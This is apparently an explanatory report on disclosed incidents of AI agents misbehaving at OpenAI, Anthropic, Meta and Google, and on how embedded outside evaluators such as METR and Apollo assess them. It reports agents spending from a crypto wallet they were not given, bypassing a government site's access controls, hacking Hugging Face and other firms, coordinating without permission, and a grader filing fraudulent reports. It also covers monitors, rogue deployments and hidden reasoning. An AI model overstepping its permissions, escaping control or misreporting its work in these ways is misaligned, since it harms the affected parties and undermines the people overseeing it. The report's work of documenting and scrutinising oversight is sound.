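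By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its models, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four that OpenAI added that week. All four happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. The agent considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned." In another, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

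OpenAI used a second AI model to grade the work of the agent that took the hospital data, but this grader did not consistently flag the problem. On 6 October, a different grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Companies need automated checks because people can't read billions of runs, but when a company uses its own models to check its own models, both may have the same faults. An outside monitor who relied on the company's graders would have this problem too.

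| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; Albanese told the public on 23 September |
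| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI published it in mid-October |
| Fraudulent reports by a grader | 6 October | By mid-October | OpenAI published it by mid-October |

OpenAI handled the October case much faster than the June ones. By then it had extended its monitoring for misbehavior to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations, and had adopted rules for publishing such cases.

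Outsiders helped bring about those rules. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six cases.

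### Intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had agents get out. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers reported a further case.

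Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Someone who checked before each test whether Anthropic's models could reach the internet could probably have found the mistake behind the four incidents there, so preventing them did not require outsiders to watch the models continuously. Anthropic's own engineers were better placed than outsiders to make this check.

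### Could an outside monitor have known sooner?

In the Hugging Face case, an outsider who received OpenAI's security alerts could have known about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. It is less clear whether this would have prevented anything, since OpenAI's staff had the same information and judged that the test could continue. An evaluator whose job was to look for agents coordinating without permission might well have judged differently, and could have told senior management what the on-call team had seen. But the agents escaped again within days of the July repair, so the evaluator would have had to persuade OpenAI to stop the tests altogether.

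The Medicare breach is a harder case because OpenAI itself didn't know about it until August. Before then, an outsider would have had to search the agents' records independently to find it. From 12 August, an outsider only needed to read the company's list of incidents. METR later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses of this kind when a company lets them look.

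Outsiders learn of an incident only after the company notices it and then tells them. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach, having taken up to 54 days to notice it and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI took two to three months to notice the cryptocurrency wallet incident and another two to six weeks to publish it. At Hugging Face, it took eight days from the first break-in to notice and one more to tell the victim. In each case, most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the incident, and better monitoring by OpenAI itself could have shortened it. These incidents are therefore stronger evidence that monitoring should be continuous than that it should be external.

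The listed incidents also show that companies do find and publish their own failures, including embarrassing ones. But they can't show how often companies fail to do so, because an incident a company kept quiet about appears on the list only if someone else discovers it. Outsiders could search DSEwiki's public edit history, but most of what agents do inside a company leaves no public record.

The case for an outside monitor is clearest for the time between a company noticing a problem and telling those affected. OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 days to confirm what its review had found among billions of runs. But it knew about a security hole in a government website while the agency running the site did not, and anyone else who found the hole in the meantime could have used it. An outside monitor with the right to warn those affected could have told Services Australia in August.

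## How do evaluators work inside AI companies, and are they independent?

An outsider could have warned Services Australia in August only if they had been inside OpenAI when its staff found the breach. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work among their employees, and by mid-November both had made agreements. The agreements differ a good deal. Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company for office space and system access will judge it harshly when they should.

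Evaluators argue that they should work inside AI companies because many risks depend on how a company runs its models, which no test of a model can reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples, including whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behavior. When OpenAI's alarm went off on 27 June, staff let the test continue. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would not have learned of that decision.

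### From invitation to report

The AI company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic picked METR, and OpenAI picked Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each Transluce employee also needs OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening people who will handle unreleased models makes sense, but the same power lets a company turn away someone it finds inconvenient.

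Next, the two sides agree on a scope. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change them as it learns more, but this first phase covers only that run. Transluce can ask for more access as its work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

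The evaluators then get desks, computers and accounts. Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Company computers help keep secrets inside the company. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Still, a small nonprofit might be an easier target than an AI company for someone trying to steal an unreleased model.

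Evaluators mostly examine records and models. Apollo Research proposes that they review checkpoints, transcripts of the model's actions, training tasks, reward signals, and how staff responded to warning signs. If a model has started deleting log files, for example, evaluators can use the checkpoints to find roughly when this began, and the tasks and reward signals may help them identify which task encouraged it.

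Evaluators also need people who can explain the records. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none. An engineer can point to the fifty documents that matter, or mention a problem that nobody wrote down.

Apollo's team can talk to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but an employee who is worried about the company is unlikely to say so if OpenAI has to be involved.

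Apollo can't publish something it learned from interviewing an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule stops evaluators from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives the company some control over which of its employees' statements about it can be published. For example, if an employee describes a document outside the agreed scope, Apollo may have no way to confirm the account without OpenAI.

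Finally, the company reads a draft and may ask for cuts or more time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when the report describes a way around a safeguard, because attackers could copy the method, but if the finding is that managers ignored an alarm, a delay mostly gives the company time to prepare its response.

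### What the companies promised and what they agreed to

METR has much wider access at Anthropic than any of the four evaluators has at OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Right to publish | Redaction and delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Ongoing | Yes, with no company veto | Anthropic can require cuts of sensitive material | None |
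| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months | Two reports | OpenAI can ask for cuts of confidential material and for a delay | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Two planned assessments | Yes | As for Apollo | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks | One report, on released models only | As for Apollo | None, but OpenAI covers the computing costs |
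| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models | Unclear | Yes, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | As for Apollo | Unclear |

#### Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent.

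METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic presents this access as a substitute for publishing everything, because some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. METR sees that information and tells the public its conclusions.

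How well this works depends on what the company redacts, and METR's November report on Anthropic lost most of its best evidence to redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. The redactions don't break Amodei's promise, because from the start he reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. He ruled out redacting a finding simply because it was unfavorable.

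Anthropic falls short of the promise mainly by extending it to so few evaluators. Others, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. It is also too early to tell whether METR will do all three jobs. Its first publications after the agreement covered the risks from Anthropic's models and the speed of the company's progress. Of the three jobs, reporting incidents would have mattered most in a case like the Medicare breach.

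#### OpenAI

Altman also promised employee-like access, and OpenAI has fallen much further short of that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff message each other.

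OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, since evaluators can have deep access to a few things and no access to the rest. Unlike employees, though, the OpenAI evaluators can't look around freely. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but suspects it is retreating from a stronger pledge by Altman. The company presented the pilots as fulfilling its White House commitments and did not mention that pledge.

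Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement lets it publish results only about released models, a restriction that seems especially hard to defend. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it would have to leave it out of its public report. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints there. That is better than reporting only to the managers in charge of the models, but the committee might keep the findings to itself.

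The Goodfire agreement is only loosely a form of oversight. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and they will use Goodfire's findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz says the agreement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

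### Minimum conditions for embedding

Six days after the two chief executives made their promises, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories of this open letter include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also include staff of METR and Transluce, who stand to gain from better access. The letter sets five conditions:

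1. **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make a payment depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
2. **Variety.** Each company invites several organizations with different expertise and viewpoints, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
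4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have some protection against lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if their findings are unflattering.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can see what the company's senior risk assessors see, and can talk to relevant staff candidly and alone.

OpenAI does well on variety, with four organizations with different specialties. It does badly on access, and a list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with candid private conversations. The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models also goes well beyond the redactions the letter allows.

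Anthropic is much closer to meeting the access condition. Its redactions might even be acceptable under the letter, which lets companies protect intellectual property. The important difference is the time limit. Evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a competitor today, but at the current pace much of it would probably be out of date in a year or two. Publishing it then would do Anthropic fairly little harm and would let other researchers check METR's reasoning.

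Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to guarantee. A contract can rule out lawsuits and a donor can promise several years of funding, but neither would stop a company from inviting a different evaluator next time.

### Testing specific claims

Once inside, evaluators have to decide what question to answer. "Is this company safe?" is too vague, because almost any evidence is compatible with either answer. Apollo Research has a narrower aim at OpenAI. It wants to know whether models try to subvert (secretly undermine) the methods that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. Apollo will try to verify or falsify four claims:

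1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Evaluators or monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a readable trace, evaluators learn little from finding nothing suspicious in the logs.

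A single clear case would falsify the third claim, but no number of clean records can fully verify it. Evaluators can only put an upper limit on how common subversion is. Suppose they pick n records at random and find nothing, using a method that catches a real case with probability q. If the true rate of subversion is r, their chance of finding nothing is

(1 − r × q)^n ≈ e^(−n × r × q)

This falls to 5% when n × r × q is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3/(n × q).

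For example, if evaluators searched a million records for subversion with a method that catches half of all cases, and found none, they could conclude that it happens in at most about 6 runs per million. OpenAI's review of its agents covered billions of runs, and that limit would allow up to about 6,000 cases in every billion. Searching ordinary records can't rule out rare cases, so Apollo is sensible to look at training and deliberate provocation too.

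Naming the claims in advance also makes it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the answer. If Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for disabling a monitor, OpenAI can't easily reply that the evaluation was about something else.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is less optimistic about verification in general. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Apollo's four claims help somewhat with standardization but less with measurement, because somebody still has to decide how strong a "strong" test must be, and reasonable evaluators could disagree.

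### Friends, funding and numbers

Evaluators also have to be willing to tell a company that its claim is false. A month before Anthropic announced that METR had started working inside the company, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on it. Gyges cited METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some staff of those companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to accountants' legal standard of independence.

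Working inside the company could make this worse. Chiodo expects auditors to get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and become friends with the people they should criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of technology law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Friendship probably makes evaluators more likely to accept a colleague's explanation without asking further questions, though it seldom makes them lie about what they found. Both the risk of capture and the evaluator's knowledge of the company grow with time. OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce is therefore worse for learning how the company works than METR's open-ended stay at Anthropic, but probably safer from capture. To limit capture, a company could keep the same evaluating organization and replace the individual staff every year or so, though the new evaluators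 would have less experience with the company.

Gyges objects to METR's finances too. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models in the form of tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as providers of access and tokens. It also received $10 million from a program of the research organization RAND, which got the money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

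These links seem less serious than the friendships. Five competing companies supply METR with tokens, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and could probably survive losing any one donor. But a donor with a large stake in Anthropic would lose money if a damaging report lowered the company's value, and METR's staff presumably know that.

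METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff. Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing. Six people looking at each agent run for one second would need about 25 years to get through a billion, but they can take samples and use software to search the rest. A lack of expertise is harder to overcome. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. METR has the money to hire such people, but many of them work at AI companies. Hiring them from there would be the quickest way to solve the staffing problem, but it would add to the social ties.

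Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, and Gyges expects METR's staff to keep that in mind. Expelling METR after a damaging report would look terrible, so the threat may not matter much in a serious dispute. It may matter more in small decisions, such as whether to press for another interview, because nobody outside would hear about them. METR cannot make Anthropic stop a training run, even one METR considers dangerous.

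Chiodo and Edwards don't trust the redaction terms either. Chiodo says a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold material back has already lost "in terms of safety." This goes too far, since nobody should publish instructions for stealing a model. Edwards predicts that companies will redact for political and commercial reasons rather than technical ones. Amodei's rule against removing findings merely because they are unfavorable helps only if someone outside Anthropic can tell why the company removed something. METR can, because it has seen the material, but readers then have to trust METR, so its independence matters even more.

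#### Links to effective altruism

Some critics object more to the evaluators' beliefs than to their friendships. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for close ties to both the movement and the companies they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives share the concern about ties to companies.

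One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

The two complaints imply opposite mistakes. An evaluator might be too lenient because they have friends at Anthropic, or too alarmed because they firmly believe AI is dangerous. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, since someone could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still trust Anthropic too much because they see it as the responsible company.

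People with similar beliefs also tend to look for the same problems. Evaluators who worry mainly about loss of control may spend little time on fraud, or on chatbots that harm children. Inviting several organizations with different outlooks, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, would help.

The alternatives also have problems. Commercial contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. They would have fewer ties to the movement but a stronger interest in future contracts. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. Competitors would work hard to find faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to copy what they saw.

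#### How the evaluators and companies reply

METR's main reply is that it takes no funding from companies that develop frontier models. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that people from these companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and it explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating any organization in which they have a financial interest. Neither rule addresses friendships between evaluators and company employees.

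METR has also denied having the role that Gyges says it can't fill. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post that predates the Anthropic agreement, METR said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. That was a good answer while METR mostly ran tests. It is less convincing now that Amodei has cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators and given the evaluators the job of checking a company's commitments.

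### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on whether independent evaluators give more honest reports about AI companies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment on factory auditors. The researchers worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

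The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, which made three changes:

- **Random assignment:** the plant no longer chose its auditor.
- **Central payment:** the auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund instead of from the plant.
- **Back-checks:** independent technical staff returned to measure a random sample of the same pollutants again.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The remaining 240 plants kept the old system.

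Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest people.

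Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

The effect would probably be smaller in AI. The Gujarat auditors measured something definite, so a second visit could show that the first reading was wrong, whereas no instrument measures whether a model would subvert its developers. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish the plants, which gave the plants a reason to respond to honest reports. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The finding about incentives carries over best, since the same auditors gave different answers when someone other than the plants chose, paid and checked them.

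#### Which of these safeguards the AI agreements have

The AI agreements include no random assignment. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff as well.

METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they evaluate, which removes the most obvious reason for auditors' leniency in Gujarat. But needing access can encourage leniency in much the same way as a fee. Evaluators of unreleased models have little to report without access, and only the company can provide it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment for early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so OpenAI will be deciding how much access to give Transluce next at about the time it reads Transluce's first report. Paying evaluators from a common fund wouldn't solve this problem unless they also had a guaranteed right of access.

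There are also no back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of an evaluator's work. OpenAI's four evaluators each cover a different subject, so they will seldom test one another's results. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but no second team checks METR's reviews, and readers can't check them while the most important evidence remains redacted. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A second organization with the same access as METR could repeat a random fifth of its analyses, which would show whether METR had been careless or too lenient. This would work best for definite questions, such as whether a monitor catches a given kind of misbehavior, and less well for overall judgments about risk.

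Assigning evaluators at random would be awkward while so few organizations can do the work, and it might send specialists in one subject to investigate another. But companies could let evaluators randomly select which training runs to examine and which employees to interview. This would make it much harder for a company to steer evaluators away from its problems, and companies could do it under existing agreements, without waiting for a regulator or a new fund.

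## What have outside evaluators found?

If friendships or the need for access made evaluators lenient, their published findings might show it, most likely as a reluctance to contradict the companies. METR carried out all four main outside assessments published between October 2025 and November 2026. It repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that its models posed little risk, but often disagreed with Anthropic's reasons.

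| Subject and date | Length | What METR could see | What the companies could hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | About ten weeks | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, written answers and calls with staff | Confidential information; Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing |
| Rogue agents inside four companies, May 2026 | A four-week window | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Any non-public information; a company could also drop out without anyone saying so |
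| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Unstated, but METR called the review lightweight | One internal risk report | Everything, since Anthropic had a veto, but it cut nothing |
| Speed of progress at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information; Anthropic cut most of the strongest evidence |

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

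In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of its risk reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It says there is a very low, though not quite negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It considers nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding a weakness in some code for a later model to exploit, or quietly doing safety research badly. One of its four authors, Karnofsky, used to work for an organization that indirectly funds METR.

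Their case relied on three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's overall conclusion and the first of its three claims, and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model may be able to act on a bad intention without writing it out. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to cheat on its tasks, but could penalize only the cheating it caught, so the model might have learned to cheat carefully, as a habit that never appears in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely because Opus 4 was so limited, and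 lowered its confidence only slightly.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of its successors. The difficulty depends largely on the company's precautions. METR thought the models of the time might conceivably have been capable of such sabotage if there were no precautions.

The most productive part of the review began when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing down thoughts about misbehaving. Such a penalty is risky because a model can learn to hide these thoughts rather than stop having them, which makes reading its reasoning a less reliable check. Anthropic first answered that this kind of pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure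 may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. Anthropic's redactions were small, and METR considered them justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it was withholding about the differences between its models.

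The review still depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty, and a company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute used for Opus 4. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. By publication it had managed only one such interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

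### Agents inside four companies

METR chose its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It asked whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

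METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It did not claim that any agents had tried. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop over the following months. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called this work the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development.

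The warning soon gained some support. OpenAI's agents started their message board on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's staff had started the agents, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but the agents coordinated and escaped in ways the staff had not planned and did not stop in time. OpenAI had taken part in METR's assessment, but that evidently didn't prevent the break-in.

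The four companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could have left the project silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth left after an awkward finding. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said it was this cautious because its work depends on good relationships with them.

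These choices probably did little harm to the main conclusion. They matter more for what the report could achieve, because the company with the worst safeguards of the four has less reason to improve them if outsiders can't identify it.

### Misalignment at Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models having aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low," as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic made this change before METR published its review, so the review doesn't explain it.

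Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that it would probably have noticed a severe misalignment affecting everything a model did, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. It acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. It also had Claude review the assessment, even though the assessment was about Claude models.

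In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access, and they relied entirely on the internal version of the company's report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

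They were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it sounds. To see why, suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If it is low, a review will say so 95% of the time. If it is high, an insensitive review will still call it low 70% of the time. After such a review finds a low risk, the chance that the risk is really high is

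(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

The review has barely changed the odds. A better review, which mistook a high risk for a low one only 10% of the time, would have reduced the chance to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an evaluator needs to report how likely it was to find a problem as well as whether it found one.

### The speed of progress at Anthropic

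METR had much better access for its November assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October, it kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI to find out how much AI was speeding up its research.

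Their published estimate relies on an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = (monthly gain since October 2025) / (monthly gain from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made progress in one year that would have taken almost two at the earlier period's pace, though this doesn't mean that its models became twice as good.

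*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could explain this result as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with an otherwise unchanged rate. Access to unreleased models gave the public better evidence of a lasting acceleration, because their scores make that explanation much harder to believe. It raised the estimate only slightly, from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had already published, to about 1.9.

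The estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation is a reason to distrust the 1.9.

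Overall, METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but did not mention that it applies only to well-specified tasks.

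#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

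Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated what the doubling implies about Anthropic's researchers. A model's capability depends on both training compute and research into better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if research alone caused the doubling, methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labor and computer experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labor, so the speedup would require four to nine times as much effective labor. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the increase was about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which is consistent with that guess, though people can misjudge their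 own productivity.

The assumption about experiments is open to challenge. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

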